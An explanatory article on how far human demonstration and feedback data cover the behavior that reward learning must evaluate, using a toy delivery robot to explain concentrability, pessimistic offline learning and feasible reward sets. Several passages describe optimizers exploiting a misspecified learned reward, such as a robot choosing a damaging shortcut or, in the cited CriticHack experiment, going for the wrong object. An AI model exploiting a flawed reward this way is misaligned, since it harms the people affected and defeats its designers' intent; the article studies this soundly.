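# What coverage of human behavior data reward learning really needs

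## What is coverage, and what does human behavior data record?

Reward learning uses machine learning to infer what people want from records of what they do and how they judge behavior. It produces a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to behavior, and engineers then train an AI system to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers use these methods because such a rule is difficult to write by hand. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what the right rule would be for a household robot or a car in a busy city, and note that even rules that look well defined can produce unexpected behavior when a system optimizes them too hard.

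Coverage is how well a dataset represents the behavior that a learner must evaluate. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a learner works from a fixed set of past records and cannot try anything new. Theorems in that field guarantee good results only when the records cover enough behavior. Records of human behavior mostly don't, because competent people repeat the same few actions, and the actions they would refuse to take rarely appear in them. Whether that is a serious problem depends on what the data is used for.

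### States, actions and a delivery robot

Suppose a robot must carry parcels from a depot to a customer, and its designers have the logs of 100 trips that human drivers made between the same two points. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, each situation the robot can be in is a state, and the depot gate is one. Each thing it can do there is an action. At the gate it has four: take the road, the alley, the bridge or the path through a garden. A transition is the move from one state to the next that follows an action, and a reward is the number that belongs to taking a given action in a given state. Adding up the rewards along a trip gives its value. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The example leaves that out.)

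| Route | Recorded trips | Value of a trip | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 98 | 1 | the usual way |
| Alley | 2 | 0.7 | slower |
| Bridge | 0 | 1.3 | no driver knew of it |
| Garden | 0 | −5 | +2 at once for speed, then −7 for damage |

These are toy numbers, but the important pattern is that the logs are missing both the best and the worst routes.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Going by the logs, the drivers' policy at the gate is to take the road with probability 0.98 and the alley with probability 0.02. Occupancy is how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the probability $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$ while following policy $\pi$. For tasks with no fixed end, Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning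 in Large State Spaces*, average over time and give later steps less weight: $d^{\pi} = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t d_t^{\pi}$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

At the gate, occupancy and policy are the same. After that they differ, because the states a policy reaches depend on its earlier actions. A driver who never enters the garden never reaches the crushed flower beds, so the logs lack both the turn into the garden and the later states where the −7 occurs.

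The support of the data is the set of state-action pairs that the drivers visit with probability above zero. A pair can be in the support and still be missing from the logs. For example, a route that drivers take once in a hundred trips has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from 100 logged trips ($0.99^{100}$), though it would turn up with more logs. The bridge is outside the support because the drivers have never heard of it, so no number of logged trips would include a crossing.

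Coverage is relative to a target policy. In Jiang and Xie's simplest version, the data cover a target policy if the people or systems that produced them had some chance of taking every action that the policy takes. The logs cover a policy of always taking the road. They also cover always taking the alley, though thinly, because they include only two alley trips, but they don't cover always taking the bridge. Theorists measure the degree of coverage with a number called the concentrability coefficient. It makes a large difference whether a theorem needs coverage of one good policy or of every candidate policy. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, calls the all-policy requirement fairly strong and hard to satisfy.

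Offline learning is often the only option. Jiang and Xie list adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as cases in which people are part of the environment, so accurate simulators are hard to build and an experiment may hurt someone. The drawback is that an offline learner's coverage is "inherited, not constructed", as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* puts it. Companies that run an automated system can improve coverage a little. Jiang and Xie mention applications that mix a small amount of random choice into the system's decisions so that the logs will be useful later. Human drivers don't randomize their choices to improve a dataset.

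Reward learning starts with even less information. Each row of a standard offline dataset records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The drivers' logs record no rewards, so a learner has to work out the value of the recorded trips as well as guess at that of the unrecorded ones. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat this as a separate class of problem, a decision process without a reward function. In the offline version, they write, the learner cannot explore behavior missing from the demonstrations, and the policy it learns stays within their support.

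### Demonstrations, comparisons and judgments

Human data come in several forms, and coverage means something different for each. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines six forms, including corrections and verbal descriptions, and three of the six matter most here.

In a demonstration, a person does the task, and researchers usually assume that the person does it as well as possible. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. In a comparison, a person looks at two stretches of behavior and says which is better or that they are equal. In a direct judgment, a person rates a single piece of behavior on a scale, which runs from 1 to 10 for Metz and colleagues.

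In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose that these, like all human feedback, are choices from a set of options, and that the person tends to choose what the reward favors. The set is explicit in a comparison, where the researcher shows the person both options, but implicit in a demonstration, where the learner assumes the person could have done anything. This assumption makes each demonstration very informative, because a single trip counts as evidence against every other trip the driver could have made. It is also risky, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody observes the implicit set and a researcher may get it wrong.

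In the delivery logs, a learner that assumes the drivers weighed all four routes will wrongly conclude from 98 road trips and no bridge trips that the road is better than the bridge. The forum post *Data for IRL* describes a similar case, in which a traveler takes a long route because they don't know about the shortcut, and the learner infers a nonexistent reward along the way to explain it. The same assumption gives the right answer about the garden, which the drivers knew about and avoided. An empty row can be evidence of what people want, but only for a learner that has information about which options they considered.

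Judgments are less confined than behavior because people can judge acts they would never perform. A customer can watch a simulated robot drive over a neighbor's flower beds and give it the lowest mark, and can also rate a trip across a bridge that no driver has found. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people can give this kind of feedback without performing near-optimally themselves. They add that people often do not demonstrate the behavior they want from a machine, whereas a question about the machine's behavior elicits that preference directly.

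Robotics already has data of this sort. In the RoboArena project, people at many sites test robot control systems, called policies. An evaluator chooses a task, several anonymous policies attempt it on the same robot, and the evaluator scores each attempt from 0 for failure to 100 for success. The policies fail often, so the data includes many failures that no one had to demonstrate. For a representative pair, the evaluator also says which attempt was better and why.

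People can still judge only the behavior that a person or machine produces for them to look at. Their judgments also depend on how much of it they see. A clip of the garden trip that ends at the customer's door shows a fast delivery but may leave out the damage.

### Why records of people are narrow

Some of the narrowness arises because researchers choose skilled demonstrators, and skilled people behave alike. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such demonstrations with the data that offline methods more often use, which are abundant, often mediocre and therefore broad. Human preference data, by comparison, are scarce and expensive, and they reflect the habits or values of particular people.

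People are also good at avoiding harm, so data on their behavior can lack examples of it. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of the self-driving car company Waymo trained a driving model on 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. The examples contained no real collisions. They wrote that the idea of avoiding collisions was therefore only implicit in the data and would not generalize well. A model that purely imitated the experts would get stuck behind a vehicle parked on a narrow street, or hit it, instead of edging past.

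Unusual situations are rare in driving logs. For *WOD-E2E*, a later Waymo dataset, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of logs for "long-tail" scenarios such as construction zones, sudden cut-ins, and animals or furniture in the road. An automated filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent, and human reviewers reduced that to roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03 percent of the total. This shows how slowly coverage grows with volume when the extra miles repeat the old ones. It doesn't show how often people drive badly, because rare situations do not necessarily involve bad driving and the logs mix human with autonomous driving.

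Xu and colleagues also widened the data by asking experts to rate, from 0 to 10, three different five-second continuations of selected moments. The car drove at most one of the three, so at least two ratings in each set are of driving that never happened.

Filtering also removes behavior from the record. In *Position* (2026), Tian, Wu and Bajcsy explain why failed robot behavior goes missing. Failures take time and can break hardware or endanger people, and when they happen anyway, researchers who want expert examples to imitate remove them. Companies also keep much of their safety-critical failure data to themselves. However, in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), Liang, Lin and colleagues point to exceptions such as RoboMIND, which includes about 5,000 real failures with notes on their causes, though they find that successful demonstrations dominate overall. Filtering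 makes an empty row even harder to interpret. If one driver had cut through the garden, the company might have deleted the trip before handing over the logs, and the count would still be zero.

Tian and colleagues blame this shortage for a weakness they measured in reward models, the trained functions that score behavior in place of a human judge. They tested how often three such models for robots ranked pairs of RoboArena attempts as the human evaluators had. The models' rankings matched the human ones 72 to 77 percent of the time on picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 percent of the time on tool use, where guessing would give 50. In the errors they examined, the models tended to score too high. In one video, a robot knocks a pot lid into a bowl it had instructions to avoid, and all three models still give high rewards. The shortage is a plausible explanation, but the comparison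 alone does not establish it, since tool use is also harder to assess for other reasons. One of the three models was OpenAI's GPT-5 working from a prompt, so the makeup of robot datasets can only partly explain its results.

Finally, some actions are missing because people do not know of them or cannot take them. The bridge is an example of the first, and a gap wide enough for a robot but too small for a van would be an example of the second. In these cases, the absence of an action is not evidence against it. Hiring better drivers would not necessarily help, since even the best driver in the depot may know no more about the bridge than the others.

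### Copying people and learning a reward to optimize

What the delivery company can do with its logs depends on which of two goals it has. Treating the two goals as one quickly makes the rest of the subject confusing.

One goal is to act as well as the recorded people. A robot that copies the drivers, including their alley trips, earns 0.994 per trip on average, and one that always takes the road earns 1. Neither needs data about the bridge or the garden, because neither will go there. Copying does need some coverage, because small errors can add up, as they did when the ChauffeurNet model ended up in situations its experts had not been in. But the data already contain most of the behavior they need to cover for this goal.

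The other goal is to learn a reward that another system can optimize, perhaps in another town where the road is closed. An optimizer searches for whatever scores highest, which may be a route that nobody took in the data. The learned reward therefore has to score the bridge above the road and the garden far below the road, even though the data contain no trips over the bridge or through the garden. If it rewards speed but doesn't penalize crossing flower beds, the garden scores 2, the bridge 1.3 and the road 1, so the robot goes through the garden, which has a true value of −5.

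The possible loss is also much larger than the possible gain. Compared with taking the road, a robot would gain 0.3 by taking the bridge and lose 6 by going through the garden. If an unrecorded route could be either one, the robot would have to be more than 95 percent sure it was the bridge for trying it to be worthwhile on average.

In practice there is a range between the two goals. Liang and colleagues write that the harder a system optimizes against a reward model, the more accurate the model needs to be. Picking the best of several finished attempts only requires ranking them correctly, while training a policy on the reward can lead it to behavior that the reward scores wrongly. They cite an experiment, CriticHack, in which training against a fixed learned reward could raise both a robot's success at its task and the number of failures in which it went for the wrong object.

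## How much coverage does offline reinforcement learning assume?

The theorems about coverage assume that the data include rewards, which the delivery logs lack. Suppose for now that the company had also logged the value of each of its 100 trips.

### Coverage as a single number

The concentrability coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often the data do:

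$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

Here $d^{\pi}$ is the policy's occupancy and $d^{D}$ is the data's. Jiang and Xie count 0/0 as 0, so pairs that the policy never visits don't matter, and they count any other number divided by 0 as infinity. Taking the drivers' 98 and 2 percent as the data's occupancy at the gate gives these coefficients:

| Policy at the gate | Largest ratio | Coefficient |
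|---|---|---|
| Always the road | 1 / 0.98 | about 1.02 |
| Always the alley | 1 / 0.02 | 50 |
| Road or alley, by coin flip | 0.5 / 0.02 | 25 |
| Always the bridge | 1 / 0 | infinite |
| Always the garden | 1 / 0 | infinite |

The lowest possible value is 1, which the drivers' own policy has. A policy that went through the garden once in a thousand trips would also have an infinite coefficient, because a single uncovered pair makes the maximum infinite, however rarely the policy visits it. Jiang and Xie describe finer versions, some of which measure coverage in features that states share.

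The ratio compares single steps rather than whole trips, which makes a large difference in long tasks. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where the data come from a policy that picks between the actions at random. For a policy that always picks the first action, the coefficient is 2 however long the task lasts. Importance sampling, an older method, reweights complete sequences of actions, so its ratio doubles with every step and exceeds a million after 20 steps.

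Counting steps also lets a learner do better than the people it learns from. Suppose a trip has two legs that meet at a junction. Half the drivers take a fast first leg and a slow second one, and the other half do the reverse. The policy that takes both fast legs has a coefficient of only 2, even though no driver ever took both, so a learner that sees the reward of each leg can combine them.

### Why the highest estimate misleads

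Sending the robot along the route with the highest average value in the logs will sometimes pick a worse route. Suppose traffic makes trip values vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of 98 road trips will then typically be off by about 0.05, and the average of two alley trips by about 0.35. The alley is truly worse by 0.3, but its recorded average will be higher than the road's about 20 percent of the time.

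More options make this worse. With ten such alleys and two recorded trips each, at least one would look better than the road nearly 90 percent of the time. Taking the maximum favors options whose errors make them look better than they are, and the largest such errors usually belong to options with few records.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not always solve the problem. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proves that for every dataset size of 500 or more, there is a two-option problem on which this rule loses almost 0.3 on average, with rewards between 0 and 1. For the loss to stay this large, the worse option has to become rarer as the dataset grows, but the rule does not guard against that.

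Routes with no records have no average, so the learner has to extrapolate. Suppose the road takes 30 minutes and the alley 36. A straight line through their values, 1 and 0.7, rises by 0.05 for each minute saved. The bridge would take 24 minutes and the garden 10, so the line predicts 1.3 for the bridge, which is right, and 2 for the garden, which is wrong by 7. Both predictions come from a line that fits the logs perfectly, so the logs can't reveal the error.

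In tasks with several steps, such errors spread backward. A learner usually estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the highest estimated value at the next state. If one unrecorded action at that next state has an inflated estimate, it raises the maximum and so inflates the estimate for every action that leads there. An offline learner never tries the unrecorded action, so it never corrects the estimate. Che calls this overestimated extrapolation. Rashidinejad and colleagues cite experiments and proofs in which ordinary offline methods diverge on narrow datasets, and they give human demonstrations as an example of such a dataset.

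### Why theorists first assumed all-policy coverage

Jiang and Xie trace the original assumption to an inequality that bounds how much such a learner can lose. Roughly, the loss depends on how far the learner's estimates are too low along the best policy's path and how far they are too high along the learned policy's path. Data on good behavior control the underestimates. The overestimates are harder to control because they matter wherever the learned policy goes, which nobody knows before the learner has seen the data.

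Theorists solved this by assuming that the data cover every policy the learner might produce. This assumption, called all-policy coverage, requires the largest coefficient among all candidate policies, $\max_{\pi \in \Pi} C_\pi$, to be finite and preferably small. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) note in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* that fitted Q-iteration, one of the most studied offline algorithms, needs coverage of all admissible policies.

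The delivery logs fail this test because of the bridge and the garden. To get the best possible result, the company would have to divide its trips equally among the four routes. Every single-route policy would then have a coefficient of 4, but 25 of every 100 vans would drive through the flower beds. Xie and colleagues call the best value any dataset could reach, here 4, the coverability of a problem.

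In longer tasks, even the best dataset may give poor coverage. If a driver faces four choices at each of ten junctions and no two paths rejoin, there are $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 routes, and no dataset can bring the all-policy coefficient below that number. The coefficient can stay small when many situations are fundamentally similar. Xie and colleagues give the example of an Atari game whose screens vary enormously but whose behavior depends on a few hidden states. Che gives Go as an example of the opposite, since nearly every state-action pair is reachable under some policy.

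### How pessimism reduces the requirement

A pessimistic learner still averages each option's recorded values, but it then subtracts a penalty that is larger for options with fewer records. The result is a lower confidence bound, a value that the option's true worth probably exceeds. The learner picks the option with the highest lower bound.

A simple penalty is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded trips. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this is two standard errors. If the recorded averages happen to equal the true values, the rule gives:

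| Route | Trips | Average | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 98 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Alley | 2 | 0.7 | 0.71 | −0.01 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0 (no data) | 1 | −1 |
| Garden | 0 | 0 (no data) | 1 | −1 |

The last two rows follow a convention of Rashidinejad and colleagues, who give an unrecorded option an estimate of zero and the penalty for a single record. (In their setting rewards are never negative, so −1 is a safe floor. For the garden, whose true value is −5, it isn't really a lower bound, but it is low enough to keep the robot out.)

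The robot takes the road. Two lucky alley trips could still mislead it, but they would now have to average more than about 1.6, which lowers the chance of choosing the alley from 20 percent to about 0.6 percent. The rule gives the bridge and the garden the same score, even though the bridge is a shortcut and the garden is a disaster, so the robot gives up the 0.3 that the bridge would have added.

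The reason this needs less coverage takes only a line of algebra. Write $R(a)$ for the true value of option $a$, $R^-(a)$ for its lower bound, and $\hat a$ for the option that the learner picks. If the bounds hold, then for any other option $a$,

$$R(\hat a) \ge R^-(\hat a) \ge R^-(a), \quad \text{so} \quad R(a) - R(\hat a) \le R(a) - R^-(a).$$

The first step holds because a lower bound is no higher than the true value, and the second because the learner picked the option with the highest bound. The right-hand side depends only on $a$, the option used for comparison. The learner's choice can be at most 0.10 worse than the road, regardless of what the logs contain about the other routes. Compared with the bridge, the limit is 2.3, which is too large to be useful.

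The guarantee is therefore relative to the behavior that the data cover well, which can be mediocre. If the drivers had made 98 trips through the alley and two by road, the lower bounds would be 0.60 for the alley and 0.29 for the road. The robot would take the alley, even though the road is better and appears in the logs.

The same argument extends to tasks with many steps. For a pessimistic learner, Jiang and Xie give this bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

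$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}}\,\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

- $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that a policy earns on average, with later rewards discounted.
- $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}$ is any policy one wants to compare it with.
- $V_{\max}$ is the largest total reward possible.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter.
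- $C_{\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}}$ is the concentrability coefficient of the comparison policy.
- $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of value functions and policies that the learner considers.
- $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.
- $n$ is now the number of recorded steps.
- The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

The bound for a learner without pessimism has the same form, but with $\max_{\pi\in\Pi} C_\pi$ in place of $C_{\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}}$. This is the only difference between all-policy and single-policy coverage. The company needs four times as much data to halve the error. It needs about 49 times as much (50/1.02) to get as strong a guarantee relative to the alley as relative to the road.

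These statements describe how error shrinks and are not meant for setting a penalty in practice. The penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use in their proof has a factor of 2,000 under the square root. In the delivery example, that penalty would be almost 12 for the road, compared with 0.10 in the table.

A company also can't check the assumption directly. The coefficient depends on where a policy would lead, which the learner knows only through the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* adds that the coefficient of the best policy involves a policy nobody has found yet. Engineers have to rely on substitutes such as estimated ratios and effective sample sizes. The algorithm behind the bound doesn't need the coefficient. It keeps every value function consistent with the data and scores each policy by the lowest value any of them assigns to it.

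How well a pessimistic learner does also depends on what it is pessimistic about. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, give an example in which two accounts of the world both fit the data. In the first, action x is worth 1 and action y is worth 0. In the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. A learner that judges each action by its worst case chooses x, which is never more than 0.02 worse than y. But some methods first adopt the account whose best action is worth less, then choose the best action under that account. They choose y, which is worth 1 less than x if the first account is true.

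### From expert data to uniform coverage

Rashidinejad and colleagues placed datasets on a range using $C^*$, the single-policy coefficient of the best policy. At one end, $C^* = 1$ and the data come from an expert who always acts optimally. At the other end, the data cover every state-action pair. If each pair makes up at least a share $\mu_{\min}$ of the records, $C^*$ is at most $1/\mu_{\min}$. People had used imitation for expert data and ordinary offline reinforcement learning for data with full coverage. Real datasets tend to fall between the two, and their owners often don't know where.

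The question was whether one algorithm could do well across the range without being told $C^*$. For tasks with a single decision in each of $S$ possible situations, the answer is yes. With $N$ records, the lower-confidence-bound rule has an expected loss of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, and the paper proves that no method can do much better in the worst case.

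With purely expert data the first term is zero and the loss shrinks as $1/N$, so ten times the data gives a tenth of the loss. In the rest of the range it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the same improvement takes a hundred times the data. Expert data gives the faster rate because every recorded action is optimal, so the learner goes wrong only in situations it has never seen, and the combined probability of those situations falls quickly as data is added. If the records mix good and bad actions, the learner has to tell their average rewards apart, and the noise in those averages shrinks more slowly.

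The fast rate lasts only if the data is very close to expert. In the delivery logs, where drivers take the road 98 percent of the time, $C^* - 1$ is about 0.02 if the road is the best available route. Ignoring constants, the slow term then becomes the larger one after about 50 records per situation. For tasks with many steps, the paper proves the fast rate only when $C^* - 1$ is about as small as $1/N$. It conjectured that the same algorithm is also optimal for intermediate values of $C^*$, where its upper and lower bounds didn't meet.

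One of the smaller results is very relevant to human data. If there is only one situation and the best action makes up more than half the records, picking the most frequent action works extremely well, better than the pessimistic rule. With several situations, it can fail no matter how many records there are. The experts may be right overall but have a bad habit at one rarely visited gate, and copying the majority preserves that habit. A learner that also has recorded rewards can overrule it.

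### When coverage is not enough

The guarantees so far assume that the learner can represent values correctly, which is easy when a table has a row for every state and action. Even for tables, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that theorists settled the minimum data requirements only very recently, and for several, but not all, of the major models. When the states are camera images, no table is possible, and the learner has to choose its estimates from a limited set of functions, such as those a neural network can express.

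Ordinary supervised learning requires only that the set of candidate functions contain the right one, a condition called realizability. Jiang and Xie use an old example to explain why this is not enough for offline reinforcement learning. In the example, the data are infinite, the calculations are exact, and a one-parameter set contains the true value function, yet the estimates diverge. The learner fits each new estimate to targets built from its previous one, and those targets can lie outside the set even if the true value function is inside it.

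The usual fix is a stronger condition called Bellman completeness, which requires that the targets the learner builds from any function in its set also be in the set. Unlike realizability, completeness can fail when the set grows, because each added function brings new targets, so a bigger network is not automatically safer.

More coverage doesn't remove the need for the condition. Che describes a result by Foster and colleagues in which the all-policy coefficient is at most 16 and the set contains the value function of every policy, yet the amount of data needed still grows with the cube root of the number of states. This happens because the data include states that no policy could reach. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose data include moments when somebody had put it on a shelf. Later work found that the same assumptions do suffice if the data are complete trajectories from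 a real policy, at least when values are linear in known features.

Liu, Snyder and Wei also showed that single-policy coverage and Bellman completeness are not enough if the learner can represent only the best policy's values, rather than those of every candidate policy, as the bound above requires. Their counterexample can be framed as a delivery problem. Two gates differ slightly in immediate reward. The better gate leads to a yard where the exit that drivers always use gives a reward of 1. The other leads to a yard where the usual exit gives 0, one of two untried exits gives 1, and the other gives −2.

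Someone who knew the exits would do almost equally well through either gate. The learner can't safely use an untried exit, so choosing the wrong gate lowers its reward by about 1. It also struggles to learn which gate leads where, because many intermediate states separate the gates from the yards and the records contain only single steps. The best policy's coefficient in this example is at most 2, and the learner considers only four value functions. Guarantees are possible again under extra conditions, such as a clear gap between the best action and the next best, or a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

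### What human data supply and what they lack

Human data cover good behavior well. The drivers' logs cover the road with a coefficient of 1.02, close to the minimum, and Che uses datasets from human drivers to illustrate single-policy coverage. Such logs also record trips that people actually made, which avoids the problem of the robot on the shelf.

Offline reinforcement learning also assumes that the data include rewards, and demonstrations don't contain any. The theory pays little attention to this. In one part of their analysis, Jiang and Xie take the reward function as known, on the grounds that learning it is a standard regression that is easy to add. But that regression needs reward labels. Without them, the column of averages in the delivery table is blank, and only the trip counts and penalties are left. A pessimistic learner can then only copy the most common choice, which is the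 route with the most trips. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that their rule also reduces to picking the most frequent action as the weight on the penalty grows without limit.

The company could fill in the column by asking customers to rate the 100 recorded trips. The regression would then have labels for the road and the alley, and if the ratings were sound, the pessimistic guarantee would apply. No driver had behaved badly, so the ratings would include no bad behavior. The guarantee would still hold, because it only limits how much the chosen policy loses compared with a covered one. It doesn't ensure that the estimate for the garden is correct.

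This makes no difference as long as the same learner applies its penalties and the robot stays at the same gate. If the road closed, the pessimistic rule would send the robot through the alley. But if the company gave the fitted reward to a system that maximizes it without the penalties, the straight line through the two rated routes would still give the garden a 2. Ruling that out by coverage alone would require the rated trips to include any route the new system might find, which is all-policy coverage.

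## What does expert behavior alone reveal about a reward?

Without ratings, the company has to work backward from what the drivers did. If they took the road when they could have cut through the garden, they presumably thought the road was better. Inverse reinforcement learning formalizes this reasoning by treating every choice as an inequality.

### Choices as inequalities

Write $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterward. It is the immediate reward $r(s,a)$ plus the average value $V(s')$ of the next state. If an expert acts optimally and takes action $e$ in state $s$, then

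$$Q(s,e) \ge Q(s,a) \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

If we ignore the two alley trips for now and suppose that the drivers always took the road, their choices at the gate imply that the road is worth at least as much as each of the alley, the bridge and the garden. The garden inequality is correct, since the road is worth 1 and the garden −5. But it only limits the total for the garden trip, so a learner can't work out from it that the −5 consists of +2 for speed and −7 for damage.

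An avoided action in a visited state is therefore evidence about the reward only if the expert knew of the action, could take it and chose well. The bridge fails the first condition because the drivers did not know about it. The inequality for the bridge limits its value to 1 or less, but the true value is 1.3, so the learner rules out the true reward. A learner that knew about the drivers' ignorance could delete this inequality, but then it would have no limit on the bridge's value.

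States that nobody visits supply no inequalities at all. No driver has ever been in the flower beds, so nothing in the logs indicates whether someone who ended up there should stop, reverse or keep going. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, point out that earlier definitions nevertheless required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including the ones it never reaches. Nobody can check that from logs. It is also unnecessary for a robot that starts where the drivers started, because a robot that takes the road never has to decide what to do in a flower bed. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the expert earn the highest possible total from the usual starting point, and they prove that this is the same as imposing the inequalities in visited states alone. (The reward in the flower beds does matter if the robot could get there some other way, for example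 by skidding off the road.)

### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward function that satisfies the inequalities. It is infinite, and many of its members are useless. It includes a reward of 0 for everything, because the road is then as good as any other route. It also includes a reward of 0 for whatever the expert did and −1 for everything else.

In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimate the set with a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The estimated set contains rewards under which no other pattern of visits would earn noticeably more than the expert's. For any reward in this set, the expert's policy is close to optimal among policies that visit no recorded state-action pair more than $B$ times as often as the expert does. The error shrinks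 as $\sqrt{|S||A|/N}$ for $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $N$ recorded trips. $B$ works much like a limit on the concentrability coefficient.

In the concentrability coefficient, a visit to an unrecorded pair counts as infinity, but Kim and colleagues count the ratio as zero and also set the pair's reward to zero. The constraint for that pair then reduces to $0 \ge 0$, which holds whatever the rest of the reward looks like. Apart from small error terms, a reward of −0.5 for the road and 0 for the garden would satisfy the constraints, and an optimizer free to take any route would go through the garden.

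The method also needs a way to avoid the all-zero reward. Kim and colleagues add trips by a policy that acts at random and pick the feasible reward with the largest gap between the expert and that policy. A few such trips were enough in their experiments, but competent drivers don't make them. People's comparisons are also easy to add, since each one is a linear inequality between two trips. The guarantee for new comparisons covers only pairs from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't cover the garden if no pair included it.

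Membership in the feasible set is all or nothing, which causes other problems. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, give the example of an expert who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One reward gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1, and another gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1. Both fall outside the feasible set, although the first is nearly right. They propose to measure how far a reward is from fitting the expert by

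$$J^*(r) - J^{E}(r),$$

the highest total reward possible under $r$ minus the expert's total. The first reward scores 0.01 and the second scores 1. The feasible set consists of the rewards that score 0.

This measure also makes learning possible when there are many states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the feasible set itself can require checking the expert's action in every state, even if the reward depends on a single known feature. In their example, if the expert takes the first of two actions in every state, any weight from 0 to 1 on that action is consistent with the expert's behavior. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, only a weight of 0 is consistent. But with a million equally likely states, that one exception changes the score of a weight of 1 by only a millionth.

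A good score still doesn't mean that a reward is correct. If the drivers always take the road, the true reward scores 0.3 because of the bridge, while the all-zero reward scores a perfect 0. A similar reward that gave the value of 1.3 to the garden instead of the bridge would also score 0.3. The measure compares the expert with the best alternative, whichever that is, because the demonstrations don't reveal which alternative is best.

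### When nobody knows where the other actions lead

The inequalities contain another unknown. The value of turning into the garden depends on where the garden path goes, and the drivers' logs record only where the road goes. No number of road trips would fill this in, so the learner can't compute the feasible set exactly. In their 2024 paper, Lazzati and colleagues bracket it with two sets that the learner can compute:

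- The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal in every world consistent with the data. These rewards are certain to be feasible.
- The super-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal in at least one such world. A reward outside it is certain not to be feasible.

The true feasible set lies between these two brackets, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no one could learn tighter brackets from the same data. If the data show where every action leads, all three sets coincide. With partial coverage, more data can improve the estimate of each bracket, but a gap between the brackets can remain.

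Lazzati and colleagues used the brackets to check three rewards against recordings of ten people driving on a simulated three-lane highway. They reduced the recordings to 80 states and three actions, and pooled all ten people's trips to learn where actions lead. A reward for doing whatever the driver did was certain to be feasible for all ten, but only because the researchers had removed some samples that their method handles badly. A handwritten reward penalized changing lanes, having a car directly ahead and having the right lane blocked. It was possibly feasible for six drivers, ruled out for four and certain for none. Its opposite was ruled out for everyone. The only reward that passed the stricter test was therefore the one that restated the drivers' behavior.

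### The "bitter lesson"

Lazzati and colleagues prove that something like this has to happen when the data come only from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. Proposition 8.1 of their paper, which they present as a "bitter lesson", states that every reward in the sub-feasible set satisfies

$$r(s,e) \ge r(s,a)$$

in each visited state, where $e$ is the expert's action and $a$ is any other. The earlier inequality was about $Q$, which includes everything that happens later. This one is about the immediate reward alone, and it is much more restrictive.

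The proof is short. A reward in the sub-feasible set has to make the expert optimal in every world consistent with the data. Since the data never show action $a$ in state $s$, one of those worlds is a world where $a$ leads to the best possible next state. In that world the expert's choice is optimal only if

$$r(s,a) + \max_{s'} V(s') \;\le\; r(s,e) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,e\big].$$

The average value after the expert's action can't be more than the maximum, so $r(s,a)$ can't be more than $r(s,e)$.

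Now consider the garden without the bridge, so that the road really is the best route. Suppose the road earns its 1 at the gate and nothing later. The true reward gives 2 for turning into the garden. It is feasible in the real world, because the −7 comes right afterward. But the logs are also consistent with a world where the garden path runs straight to the customer's door without crossing any flowers. In that world the garden trip would earn 2, which is more than the road's 1, and the drivers would have been wrong to take the road. The true reward is therefore not in the sub-feasible set.

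A learner that accepts only rewards it can be sure of must therefore attach the penalty to the turn, for example by giving −5 for entering the garden and nothing for crushing flowers. It can't represent an action that is attractive at first and harmful later, although much of what careful people avoid is like this. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that this restriction brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to copying the expert, with the same limitations.

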